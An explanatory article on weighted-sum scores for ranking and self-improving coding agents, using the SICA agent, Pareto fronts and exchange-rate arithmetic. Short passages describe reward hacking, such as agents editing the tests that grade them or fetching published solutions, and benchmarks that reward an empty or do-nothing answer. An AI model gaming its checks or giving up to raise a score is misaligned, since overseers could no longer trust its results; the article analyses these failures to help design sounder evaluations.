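# Fixed-weight scores for speed, cost and quality, and how optimising them goes wrong

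## The fixed-weight score and the case for it

A fixed-weight score is the sum of several measurements of the same thing, each multiplied by a weight chosen beforehand. It is also called a weighted sum or linear scalarisation. Engineers use such scores to rank language models, to guide programs that search for better software, and to train models by trial and error. The measurements are often quality, cost and speed, and improving one tends to worsen another.

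Coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, editing and running software, are a typical case. *Robo-SWE* (Haratian, Ansari et al., 2026) tested several of them on 236 repair tasks from public robotics projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 56.5% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.47 per attempt, and the company's Claude Sonnet 5.5 resolved 45.8% at $0.10. If Opus also took ten minutes per task and Sonnet took four (invented times), a team with a backlog of bugs could reasonably prefer either one.

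A person can look at the speed, cost and quality figures and decide case by case. *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, relies on readers to do this. It charts cost and time separately from a quality index, and warns that the index does not directly measure a reader's own priorities on cost or time. A program that runs overnight, writes a new version of an agent every twenty minutes and may keep only one has no person to make that decision, so it needs a rule that picks a winner from any two versions.

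### Dominance and the Pareto front

A component is a measured quantity, and a candidate is one version of the thing being optimised, such as an agent, prompt, program or policy. Two candidates can be compared without weights if one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Haratian and colleagues ran each of five setups three times on all their tasks. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, are from OpenAI, and "effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

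| Setup | Tasks resolved | Cost per attempt | Setups that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.5% | $0.47 | none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | 54.1% | $0.43 | none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | 52.5% | $0.23 | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.4% | $1.24 | Opus and both Sol setups |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45.8% | $0.10 | none |

Three setups resolve more tasks than Astra for less money, so a buyer who cares only about these two components has no reason to pick Astra. The other four setups make up the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other available candidate dominates. Moving from one of these four to another improves one component and worsens the other.

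This test can rule out many options. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, fewer than a third of the tested models were on the accuracy-cost front for an average benchmark, and the most expensive run was on it in only one of nine benchmarks. But the fronts are based on noisy averages. The uncertainty intervals around the five resolve rates above overlap, and more runs could conceivably put Astra back on the front. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compared 35 pairs of neighbouring agents on such fronts and could not establish a difference in accuracy for 27 of them. In one comparison over 48 software tasks, a run that cost $34.16 trailed the $170.78 leader by 14.6 percentage points, and even that gap was statistically unresolved.

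Even with perfect measurements, the table would still have four candidates and no winner. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object that a Pareto front offers no way to rank a cheap, error-prone model against an expensive, accurate one, and they propose a weighted sum instead.

### The formula, and the units

For a candidate *x* with *m* components, the fixed-weight score is

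S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x)

where each f is the value of one component and each w its weight. Components of which the user wants less, such as cost, enter with a minus sign or after a conversion that makes higher values better. The weights usually sum to 1. A stakeholder for whom latency matters three times as much as memory use would set them at 0.75 and 0.25, in an example from Chen and Li (2022), in *The Weights can be Harmful*.

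The ratio of two weights, given their units, determines how much of one component offsets one unit of another. Zellinger and Thomson express these trade-offs in dollars. Their score for a single query is −(C + λ_L·L + λ_E·E), where C is the cost of the answer, L is the waiting time in seconds, and E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. λ_L is what the user would pay to save a second, and λ_E is what the user would pay to avoid an error.

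If waiting is free, this score ranks Opus above Sonnet in the table whenever a failed task costs the user more than about $3.46, which is the $0.37 difference in cost divided by the 0.107 difference in failure rate. If waiting costs $1 a minute, the six extra minutes in the invented example raise that threshold to about $60. Among all five setups, with waiting free again, Sonnet ranks first when a failure costs less than $1.94, Sol at medium effort ranks first between $1.94 and $6, and Opus ranks first above $6. Sol at maximum effort never ranks first, whatever a failure costs, even though no other setup dominates it. This is a peculiarity of weighted sums that comes up again under the third premise below.

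Many users have no dollar price for a second or a percentage point, so they normalise instead, rescaling components with different units to a common range before adding them. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), a framework for choosing language models in high-stakes work such as criminal justice, uses the common min–max method. This subtracts the lowest value among the candidates from each value, then divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest values, so that every component runs from 0 to 1.

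Normalisation can change the winner. When accuracy and cost each have a weight of one half and are normalised over the five setups in the table, Opus wins with 0.34 and Sol at medium effort comes second with 0.26. Removing Astra, the one setup that no buyer would choose, shrinks the range of costs from $1.14 to $0.37. The score of Opus then drops to zero, and Sol at medium effort wins with 0.14. The weights are the same, but the exchange rate has fallen from about 11 cents per percentage point of accuracy to about 3.5 cents. A fixed-weight score therefore has fixed exchange rates only if its user also fixes the bounds of the normalisation. There is also no standard normalisation method. Chen and Li compared four on a range of software problems and found that none was best throughout.

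### Selecting and training

An optimiser can use the same formula in two quite different ways.

In iterative search, the score only selects which candidate to build on. *ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind over agent harnesses, the prompts, tools and control logic around a language model, while leaving the model itself unchanged. An optimiser reads the records of earlier runs, edits a parent harness to produce a new one, runs both on the same tasks and decides whether the new one should go forward. SICA, the self-improving coding agent discussed in the next section, also uses iterative search. Such searches often keep an archive of earlier candidates from which the next round can start, so a poor choice need not be final.

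In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts with higher scores become more likely. Each update overwrites the old parameters, so the old behaviour is lost unless someone saved a copy of them.

A search that keeps the top candidate uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them all would change nothing. Training generally responds to their size as well, because an attempt that beats the average by a wide margin changes the parameters more than one that barely beats it. A search usually scores a candidate on averages over many tasks, while training typically scores single attempts, so a quick failure and a slow success on the same task each get their own score. With a badly chosen score, a search picks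 the wrong candidate from a list that something else wrote, whereas training can produce behaviour that nobody proposed. This distinction is less clear when the model that writes the edits can read the score and optimise for it.

### Proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that an optimiser targets instead of what its user wants. Passing the developers' tests is a proxy for a correct repair, and Haratian and colleagues warn that wrong patches can pass such tests and valid ones can fail.

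Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once someone optimises it. For example, the number of tests an agent passes may be a good measure of its quality if nobody has tuned it to those tests, but a much poorer one after a thousand rounds of selection on them.

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that lowers the true objective. On coding benchmarks, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* uses the term for an agent that earns the reward without showing the capability being tested, for example by editing the tests that grade it or fetching a published solution.

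### The case for a fixed-weight score

A fixed-weight score is practical because it gives each candidate one number. Comparing a new candidate with the best so far takes one subtraction, whereas a test for dominance may not rank the two. A ratio such as repairs per dollar is just as compact, but it ignores the cost of a failure. On the figures above, Sonnet resolves about 4.6 tasks per dollar and Opus 1.2, and Sonnet would keep its lead however much each failure cost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a ratio can favour a configuration that is cheap but falls below the minimum acceptable accuracy.

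Weights also record a team's priorities. Komarla and Szymanski call them "explicit and auditable", and point out that a later reader can use them to tell whether a model won on quality or on price. Writing the weights down before seeing the results also makes it harder for a team to adjust the criterion to suit a favourite. Most software researchers search with the weighted sum when they have weights.

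A fixed-weight score is of little use unless the candidate with the highest sum is the one the user wants. The argument that this is so rests on four premises. If all four hold, a user can set the weights once and leave the optimiser to run.

1. The user's preferences amount to constant exchange rates. This is a natural assumption where harms add up. If every failed repair costs a developer the same half hour, twenty failures cost exactly twice as much as ten, and a straight sum is the right way to count them. Such prices can also come from data. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start from a malpractice payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a two-thirds chance that a lawsuit stems from a genuine error, and one error per hundred diagnoses. The expected payout per error is then $500,000 × (2/3 × 0.00001) / 0.01, or about $333. The same passage also puts the price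 at about $1,000, so these are rough figures. Rough figures may be enough: the two authors find that the best model often stays the same over a wide range of prices, much as Opus wins in the table at any price of failure above $6.

2. The components measure what the user cares about and omit nothing important. For software work the instruments look good, since tests check the code, invoices record the cost and clocks record the time. If something is missing, the formula has room for another term, and Zellinger and Thomson add one for questions that a model declines to answer. The difficulty lies in knowing what is missing. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, count how often a simulated user has to correct an agent along the way, because two agents can reach equally good code while making very different demands on the person who supervises them. A sum of test results, dollars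 and minutes has no term for that. Even an invoice can mislead: Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated one run with a published cost of $489.29 and arrived at $41.76, a gap that they trace to the accounting of cached prompts.

3. An optimiser told to raise the sum ends at the best available trade-off. Part of this is provable. If all the weights are positive, the candidate with the highest sum cannot be a dominated one, because any candidate that dominated it would have a higher sum still. Zellinger and Thomson also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, varying the prices reaches every point on the Pareto front, so that choosing weights is the same as choosing a trade-off. The five setups in the table do not meet those conditions, which is why Sol at maximum effort never wins. The proof also concerns the true maximum of the sum, and a real search may stall before it gets there.

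4. Judging every step by the sum preserves earlier gains. If the optimiser accepts a new candidate only when its score is higher, the score of the current candidate can never fall, and progress works like a ratchet. What the ratchet holds is the total. A large enough saving in time can pay for a regression, the loss of performance that an earlier candidate had, and the sum will still go up. Qian and colleagues have a different worry, that a search which applies the user's final preferences at every step will throw away versions that look too expensive now but that later edits could have made both good and cheap.

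## What the weights pay for: a coding agent scored on quality, cost and time

The case for a fixed-weight score assumes that the user would trade quality, cost and time at constant rates. SICA, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, is a good test of this assumption. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) gives the score's weights, its limits on cost and time, and the average results of all sixteen versions of the agent. These figures are enough to work out how much quality could be lost for each dollar or minute saved without lowering the score.

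### The loop and the run

SICA begins as a basic agent that can open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands, use a calculator and submit an answer. It can pass parts of a task to sub-agents for coding, problem solving and reasoning. A separate language model, the overseer, monitors each run and can warn the agent or cancel its work if it gets stuck in a loop.

The improvement loop has four steps:

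1. The current version attempts a fixed set of benchmark problems.
2. The system stores the results in an archive.
3. The version with the highest score so far reads the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code, which can take about an hour.
4. The new version goes back to step 1.

An earlier system, ADAS, left the editing to a separate agent that never changed. In SICA, the best agent edits itself, so the choice in step 3 determines both the code that the next version inherits and how skilled its editor is. The language model inside the agent stays the same throughout, so the score is used only to choose between versions of the agent.

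The main run took 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of the work, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the reasoning sub-agent. The problems came from four benchmarks. Fifty were chosen at random from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real issues from open-source projects and each fix must pass tests. Another 50 came from LiveCodeBench, which resembles competitive programming. Robeyns and colleagues built the other two benchmarks. In one, the agent edits a file to match a later version, and in the other, it finds where a codebase defines a given symbol.

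The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% at iteration 14 and ended at 51%. With 50 questions, each score has a standard error of five to seven percentage points, so the overall rise is well outside the noise, but many of the changes between iterations are not. Average cost fell from $1.91 to $1.70 per problem, and average time fell from 130 to 115 seconds. Robeyns and colleagues caution that their five-minute time limit may have lowered the starting scores, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. Some of the gain in quality therefore probably came from speed, since a faster agent finishes more problems within the time limit.

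There was little to improve in a second run, on mathematics and science questions. o3-mini alone scores 87% on one of the two question sets and 79% on the other, while the whole agent averaged 76%. The main agent often just forwarded the question to o3-mini.

Other self-improving agents have since scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 50% to 78.3% on other subsets of SWE-bench Verified, but those agents used different models and tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable with SICA's.

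### The exchange rates

SICA's score, which Robeyns and colleagues call a utility, combines the benchmark result (between 0 and 1), the cost in dollars and the time in seconds:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Because min(1, cost/$10) cannot exceed 1, the cost term falls steadily from 0.25 for a free attempt to 0 at $10, and stays at 0 above that. The time term falls in the same way over 300 seconds. If an attempt reaches 300 seconds, the system cancels it and halves U, so that work done before the timeout still earns partial credit.

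Below these limits, the exchange rates are constant. One percentage point of score adds 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 to U, one dollar subtracts 0.25/10 = 0.025, and one second subtracts 0.25/300, or about 0.00083. A one-point gain in score therefore offsets an extra $0.20 per problem (0.005/0.025) or an extra 6 seconds per problem (0.005 ÷ (0.25/300)).

These rates are easier to judge per solved problem. An agent that solves one more problem in a hundred may spend 20 cents more on each of the hundred, or $20 for the extra solution. A dollar is worth 30 seconds, so a minute of waiting costs $2 and an hour $120. In Zellinger and Thomson's terms, an error costs $20 and a second costs about 3.3 cents.

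Whether these prices are acceptable to a user depends on the work. Paying $120 an hour may be reasonable when a programmer is waiting for the answer, but it is very high for an agent that runs overnight. Paying $20 for a repaired bug is low if a developer would otherwise spend an afternoon on it. Robeyns and colleagues describe quality, cost and speed as things people commonly want from an agent, and they set the weights directly instead of deriving them from prices. A weight of one half on quality looks generous next to two weights of one quarter, and it is hard to see that this values a repaired bug at $20 without doing the division.

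A user who knows the prices can instead calculate the weights from them. Suppose a solution is worth $100, saving a minute of waiting is worth $2, and the limits stay at $10 and 300 seconds. The full range of quality is then worth $100, and the full ranges of cost and time are worth $10 each. The weights are therefore in the ratio 100:10:10, or about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08.

### How the limits set the prices

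The $10 limit determines both where the cost term reaches zero and how much each dollar counts in U. With SICA's weights, one percentage point of quality is always worth 2% of the cost limit, which is 10 cents with a limit of $5, 20 cents with $10 and $2 with $100. Raising the limit to $100 so that the agent could attempt harder problems would therefore also make it worthwhile to spend ten times as much on each point of quality, even with the same weights. Likewise, doubling the time limit to ten minutes would raise the time worth spending on a point from 6 seconds to 12.

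SICA's limits at least stay fixed during the run, so removing a version from the archive doesn't change the utility of any other version, whereas under min–max normalisation it can.

Once an attempt passes $10, the formula does not penalise further spending. An agent that spent $2 on each of ten problems would spend $20 in total and have an average cost term of 0.200. An agent that spent 50 cents on each of nine problems and $100 on the tenth would spend $104.50, yet its average cost term would be better, at 0.214. Robeyns and colleagues also mention "per-problem cost limits", which are separate from the formula and may have stopped an agent long before it spent $100.

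At the time limit, the penalty for an extra second jumps instead. A correct answer that costs $2 and arrives just before 300 seconds has a utility of about 0.70. If the system cancels the agent a moment later, with the same correct work in place, the utility is 0.35. That drop is equivalent to losing 70 percentage points of quality, while an ordinary second is equivalent to losing a sixth of a point. SICA's score therefore has constant exchange rates only below both limits. Users may well want this, because an agent that never finishes is a nuisance, but it already departs from the first premise.

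### An agent that does nothing

A hypothetical do-nothing agent stops at once, so it solves nothing and its cost and time are about zero. Under the formula, it gets full marks for cost and time, and therefore a utility of 0.5. A perfect agent that spends $10 and just under 300 seconds on every problem also scores 0.5, because it gets full marks for quality and nothing else.

| Attempt at one problem | Quality term | Cost term | Time term | U |
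|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once, no answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Correct, $10, 299 seconds | 0.50 | 0 | about 0 | 0.50 |
| Correct, $2, 120 seconds | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Wrong, $2, 120 seconds | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Correct but cancelled at 300 seconds, $2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35, after halving |

An attempt that fails scores lower than no attempt. So does any attempt that runs out of time, because its score is halved to at most 0.375, even if the work is perfect and costs nothing. For attempts that finish within both limits, trying has a higher expected score than not trying only when the chance of success is greater than cost/$20 + time/600 s. The starting agent used $1.91 and 130 seconds on an average problem, so it needed a success rate of about 31% to score better than making no attempt.

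The starting agent scored 17% on SWE-bench Verified. If that benchmark alone had supplied the quality term, the agent's utility would have been 0.085 + 0.202 + 0.142, or about 0.43. On the same basis, six of the sixteen versions score clearly below the do-nothing agent and three more score level with it. These figures use cost and time averages over all four benchmarks, and SWE-bench problems tend to take longer than the others, so the true figures for SWE-bench alone would probably be lower. In the actual run, the easier benchmarks raised the starting agent's average quality to about 0.50 and its utility to about 0.59, above the do-nothing agent's.

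The tie between the perfect agent and the idle one is defensible. If a solution is worth $20, and the perfect agent uses $10 of computing and $10 of waiting to produce it, the user gains nothing by running the agent. The number 0.5 is not a problem in itself either. Apart from the timeout rule, subtracting 0.5 from every utility would leave the order of the agents unchanged and put the idle agent at zero, which suits an option that neither gains nor loses anything.

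This defence works for a user who actually accepts those exchange rates. It does not help someone who chose 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 because quality matters most to them, and who would hardly call a perfect agent and an idle one equally good. For that person the exchange rate is not constant, because saving a dollar is worth something only when the agent does its job. A plain sum cannot capture this, but a rule that gave credit for cost and time only on solved problems would.

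### How benchmarks score an empty answer

The figure of 0.5 assumes that an empty answer earns nothing for quality, which is not true of every benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a trivial agent that returned empty responses passed them. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Under SICA's formula, the trivial agent would have a utility of about 0.69, while the GPT-4o agent could not exceed 0.675 even if it cost nothing and took no time.

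The free credit varies widely between benchmarks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that a do-nothing run satisfies only the 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks that require no output and no change to the database. In an extreme case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent read a chapter it was supposed to summarise and then stopped. The software gave the empty submission a perfect score, although the benchmark's own validity check had marked it invalid. Such an attempt would score close to SICA's maximum of 1.

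SICA's own file-editing benchmark may be open to a milder form of this. It measures how close the final file is to the target, and Robeyns and colleagues chose edits that were neither trivial nor complete overwrites, so an untouched file might already be quite close to the target. If untouched files averaged a closeness of more than 0.74, and the do-nothing agent scored zero on the other three benchmarks, its utility would exceed the starting agent's 0.59. Whether untouched files score that high is unknown. The starting agent, which did edit the files, averaged 0.82.

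A different normalisation can remove this kind of unearned credit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) rescales each quality measure as (s − b)/(a − b), where s is the agent's result, b is the result of uninformative answers and a is the result of perfect answers. An agent that delivers nothing then scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Applying this to SICA would remove any credit for untouched files, but the do-nothing agent would still score 0.5 from cost and time.

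Robeyns and colleagues do not state how SICA scores an empty answer. The README of its public code, available in ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, describes files of per-problem results and summary metrics but gives no rule for empty answers either. The researchers also do not report any version that learned to give up to save money or time. The agent did have a tool for exiting early, and the overseer's instructions recommend doing so when a task has become hopeless after repeated failures. But the changes they list are mostly better ways to edit files and find symbols, and none makes the agent quit sooner.

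This is reassuring about one short run but is weak evidence about longer ones. The starting agent was already above 0.5 on the mix of benchmarks, so an edit that made it give up at once would probably have lowered its utility. If the search had used only the hard problems in SWE-bench, the same edit would have counted as an improvement. The search was also small, at fifteen edits, and the language model that wrote them was instructed to find improvements but had not been trained with a reward for raising U.

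### Rescoring the later versions

The versions that worked show a more ordinary consequence of the exchange rates. Robeyns and colleagues publish the components of each version's utility but not the utility itself, so the last column below applies their formula to their averages, with the plain mean of the four benchmarks as the score.

| Iteration | SWE-bench Verified | Mean of four benchmarks | Cost | Time | U (approximate) |
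|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.498 | $1.91 | 130.2 s | 0.593 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.600 | $1.77 | 107.0 s | 0.667 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.593 | $1.58 | 103.9 s | 0.670 |
| 14 | 0.53 | 0.620 | $2.20 | 117.1 s | 0.657 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.633 | $1.70 | 114.5 s | 0.678 |

The limits and the timeout penalty apply to each problem separately, so utility calculated from averages is only approximate. Problems that cost more than $10 would make the true utility higher than the table shows, and timeouts would make it lower. Either effect could reverse some of the small gaps in the last column.

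Iteration 12 gets a higher score than iteration 14, although it solves nine percentage points fewer of the SWE-bench Verified problems and does worse on three of the four benchmarks. Averaged over all four, its quality is 2.75 points lower. It saves 62 cents per problem, which is worth 3.1 points under SICA's weights, and 13 seconds, which is worth another 2.2. A user who cared mainly about repairing real software would probably choose iteration 14 if the difference in repairs is real, but with only 50 questions it may be due to chance.

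With waiting still priced at $2 a minute, iteration 12 scores higher than iteration 14 if a solution is worth less than about $39, and lower if it is worth more. Raising the cost limit from $10 to $100 while keeping all three weights the same also reverses their ranking, but only by a small margin.

In SICA's loop, this ranking would decide which version writes the next one. On the utilities in the table, iteration 12 would have written iteration 15, whereas iteration 14 would have been chosen on average quality alone. Iteration 15 turned out better than both, so there is no sign that the formula did harm at that step. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) also questions whether a version's own results should decide if it writes the next one, because an agent with a high benchmark score can have unproductive descendants while a weaker agent's descendants improve further. It proposes judging a version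 by the success of its descendants instead.

The exact prices matter much less for the final choice. If waiting costs $2 a minute, iteration 15 ranks first whenever a solution is worth more than about $12. Iteration 12 ranks first between about $8.50 and $12, and below $8.50 the user is better off running nothing. A solution could therefore be worth ten times SICA's $20 without changing the winner. Quality accounts for about 79% of the rise in utility from the starting agent to iteration 15, compared with 15% for time and 6% for cost. The fixed weights did no visible damage here because the run produced a version that was good on all three components.

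On average quality, cost and time, iterations 10, 12 and 15 form the Pareto front of the sixteen versions. Iteration 14 is not on it because iteration 15 is better in quality, cheaper and faster. Iteration 10 is on the front because it is faster than iteration 15 and slightly better in quality than iteration 12, but it would not rank first under any set of positive weights.

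## Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot choose

Iteration 10 of SICA and GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort are both on a Pareto front, but no set of positive weights would rank either first. This limit is geometric and applies to every weighted sum, however carefully its user sets the weights.

### The sliding line

Suppose a search has three candidates, each scored from 0 to 1 on quality and cheapness. A = (1, 0) does perfect work and spends the whole budget. B = (0, 1) is the do-nothing agent. C = (0.45, 0.45) is middling on both. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

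With a weight of w on quality and 1 − w on cheapness, A scores w, B scores 1 − w, and C scores 0.45 for every w. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so A or B beats C under any weights.

On a chart with quality on one axis and cheapness on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Raising the sum slides the line outwards without turning it, and the winner is the last candidate it touches. The winner is always on the edge of the candidates' convex hull, the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. C sits in a dent behind the straight segment from A to B, so the line passes C before it reaches the last of A and B, and C cannot win. With three components, the line becomes a plane.

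To prove this, suppose that some mixture of A and B, tA + (1 − t)B with t between 0 and 1, is better than C on every component. With positive weights, the mixture then scores higher than C. Its score is t·S(A) + (1 − t)·S(B), which cannot exceed the larger of S(A) and S(B), so A or B must also score higher than C. Conversely, by the supporting hyperplane theorem, every point on the boundary of a convex hull has a line or plane through it with the whole hull on one side. For a point on the outer edge of the front, the slope of that line or plane gives weights under which the point at least ties for first place.

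The two real cases follow the same pattern. Sending 60% of the robotics repairs to Sol at medium effort and 40% to Opus would resolve 54.1% of them, as many as Sol at maximum effort, at an average of $0.33 instead of $0.43. Sending a quarter of SICA's problems to iteration 15 and the rest to iteration 12 would give an average quality of 0.603 at $1.61 and 106.6 seconds, compared with 0.600 at $1.77 and 107.0 seconds for iteration 10.

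A weighted sum's inability to choose C only matters to a user who wants C. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates this with a mine owner who can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. If the owner sells everything at market prices, income is a weighted sum and the poorer site is worth less. An owner who has to keep two clients with different needs at least partly satisfied may still prefer the mixed site, even though no set of prices would make it the highest-earning one.

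### A rule that picks the balanced candidate

A rule that ranks candidates by their worst component does select C, because the worst component of A and B is 0 and that of C is 0.45. This is the simplest case of Chebyshev scalarisation, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev and often spelled Tchebycheff. The general rule measures how far a candidate falls short of an ideal value zⱼ on each component and keeps only the largest weighted shortfall:

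T(x) = maxⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − fⱼ(x))

The candidate with the lowest T wins, and the winner still depends on the weights. With an ideal of (1, 1), C wins when the weight on quality is between about 0.35 and 0.65, A wins above that range, and B wins below it. Points with equal T form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains that a corner can touch a front of any shape, including the bottom of a dent.

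The rule has its own drawbacks. It looks only at the worst component, so it rates (0.45, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.90) as equally good, although the second dominates the first. The 2014 survey avoids such ties by adding a tiny multiple of the weighted sum. More seriously, the result depends on whether the user averages before or after scoring, whereas a weighted sum gives the same answer either way. In the survey's example, two steps earn (0, 3) and (3, 0), with an ideal of (3, 3) and equal weights. Their total equals the ideal and gets a perfect score of 0, but the steps get −1.515 each when scored separately.

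### When mixing is acceptable

A defender of the weighted sum can reply that C is not worth having, because using A for half the tasks and B for the other half gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates C. Since B does nothing, this mixture means attempting every other task. That is sensible for a backlog of equally important bugs, where quality is the share repaired, because the mixture repairs 50% of the bugs for 50% of the budget, while C repairs 45% for 55%.

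More generally, a weighted sum can reach every optimal trade-off if the system may choose at random between solutions. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that picks at random between two trained networks for each input. Its expected error on each task is the average of the two networks' errors, so such mixtures fill in the dents in the front and a weighted sum can then reach all of it. In reinforcement learning, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may act at random, and shows by example that they may miss some if policies must be deterministic.

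A weighted sum can reach a mixture of A and B, but it cannot select a particular one. When w is 0.5, the half-and-half mixture ties with A, with B and with every other mixture of the two. When w is 0.51, A alone scores highest. Qiu and colleagues prefer Chebyshev scalarisation partly because its weights give better control over which policy results.

Mixing is also acceptable only if good results on some tasks can make up for bad results on others. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that trades the chance of a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome, so a good average across patients does not help one who fared badly. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the example of a commuter who has to arrive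 at work on time every day, not just on average.

A user who applies the score to average results is maximising what the field calls the "scalarised expected return", and one who scores each outcome and then averages is maximising the "expected scalarised return". If the score equals the lowest component, scoring the average results gives the mixture of A and B 0.5, which beats C. Averaging the individual scores gives the mixture 0, which loses to C, because every task has either no quality or no cheapness.

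Speed, cost and quality can differ in whether a good result on one task makes up for a bad result on another. A company that pays for its agents monthly can offset an expensive task against a cheap one. A person waiting for an urgent answer gains nothing from someone else getting a quick one. For quality, it depends on the work. Fixing half of the bugs may be worth half as much as fixing all of them, but a translator who needs twenty readable chapters has little use for ten perfect chapters and ten blank ones.

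### Evenly spaced weights

A team that is unsure of its weights can run the optimiser with many sets of weights and inspect the winning solutions. Das and Dennis (1997) pointed out in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* that this sweep misses every point in a dent in the front, and that even without dents, evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced solutions.

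The unevenness arises because each weight corresponds to the point where the front has a particular slope, and slope changes unevenly along most curves. On an invented front where cheapness equals 1 − q² and q is quality, the weighted sum wq + (1 − w)(1 − q²) is highest at q = w/(2(1 − w)) for w up to two thirds, and at q = 1 for any larger w.

| Weight on quality | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 to 1 |
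|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the winner | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

Raising the weight on quality from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.06 to quality, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.25 and reaches the end of the front, so four of the eleven weights (0.7 to 1) give the same candidate. Solutions at qualities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would need weights of 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67, which nobody could guess without already knowing the curve. Here a weight of 0.7 selects the highest-quality candidate however poorly it does otherwise, although 0.7 may sound like a moderate preference.

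Das and Dennis later proposed a different method and proved that evenly spaced settings of its parameters produce evenly spaced solutions. *SURF* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weights to move along the front at an even pace. It assumes hidden convexity, which guarantees that some set of weights reaches each point.

### When preferences add up

Geometry determines which candidates a weighted sum can pick. Decision theory addresses whether an additive score represents the user's preferences in the first place, and the standard treatment is Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. When there are three or more components and outcomes are known with certainty, the main condition is mutual preferential independence. It requires that trade-offs among some attributes "not depend on the instantiations of the remaining attributes" (*Multiattribute Utility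 Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, 2015). For instance, how much a user would pay to save a minute must not depend on whether the answer is right.

An agent that sometimes fails offers gambles, not certain outcomes, and there the requirement is stricter. Under additive independence, the user cares how likely each level of each component is but not how the levels are combined. The lecture notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* express this as a choice between two lotteries, which can be applied to speed and correctness:

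- The matched lottery gives a right answer quickly or a wrong answer slowly, with equal chances.
- The crossed lottery gives a right answer slowly or a wrong answer quickly, with equal chances.

In both lotteries the answer is right half the time and quick half the time, so an additive score must rate them equally. Some users would too, such as a programmer who sits idle until the agent finishes, because a minute of waiting costs the same salary whether the answer is right or wrong. An engineer dealing with an outage would probably prefer the matched lottery, because a correct repair is worth more the sooner it arrives and a wrong one is worthless at any speed. Somebody with a deadline an hour away might prefer the crossed lottery, because a quick failure leaves time for another attempt. Saving a second on a wrong answer can therefore be worth less than, more than or as much as saving one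 on a right answer, depending on the user.

Cost usually passes the test more easily, because the provider charges for failed attempts too. But it fails the test for a user who values low cost only if the agent does its job, as in the objection to SICA's do-nothing agent.

Averages don't show how the levels of different qualities combine in individual results. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolves harnesses for coding agents and counts a task as solved only if the agent's code both works and resists attack. If 70% of the programs work and 73% are secure, the share that are both could be anything from 43% to 70%, but a weighted sum of the two averages is the same throughout that range.

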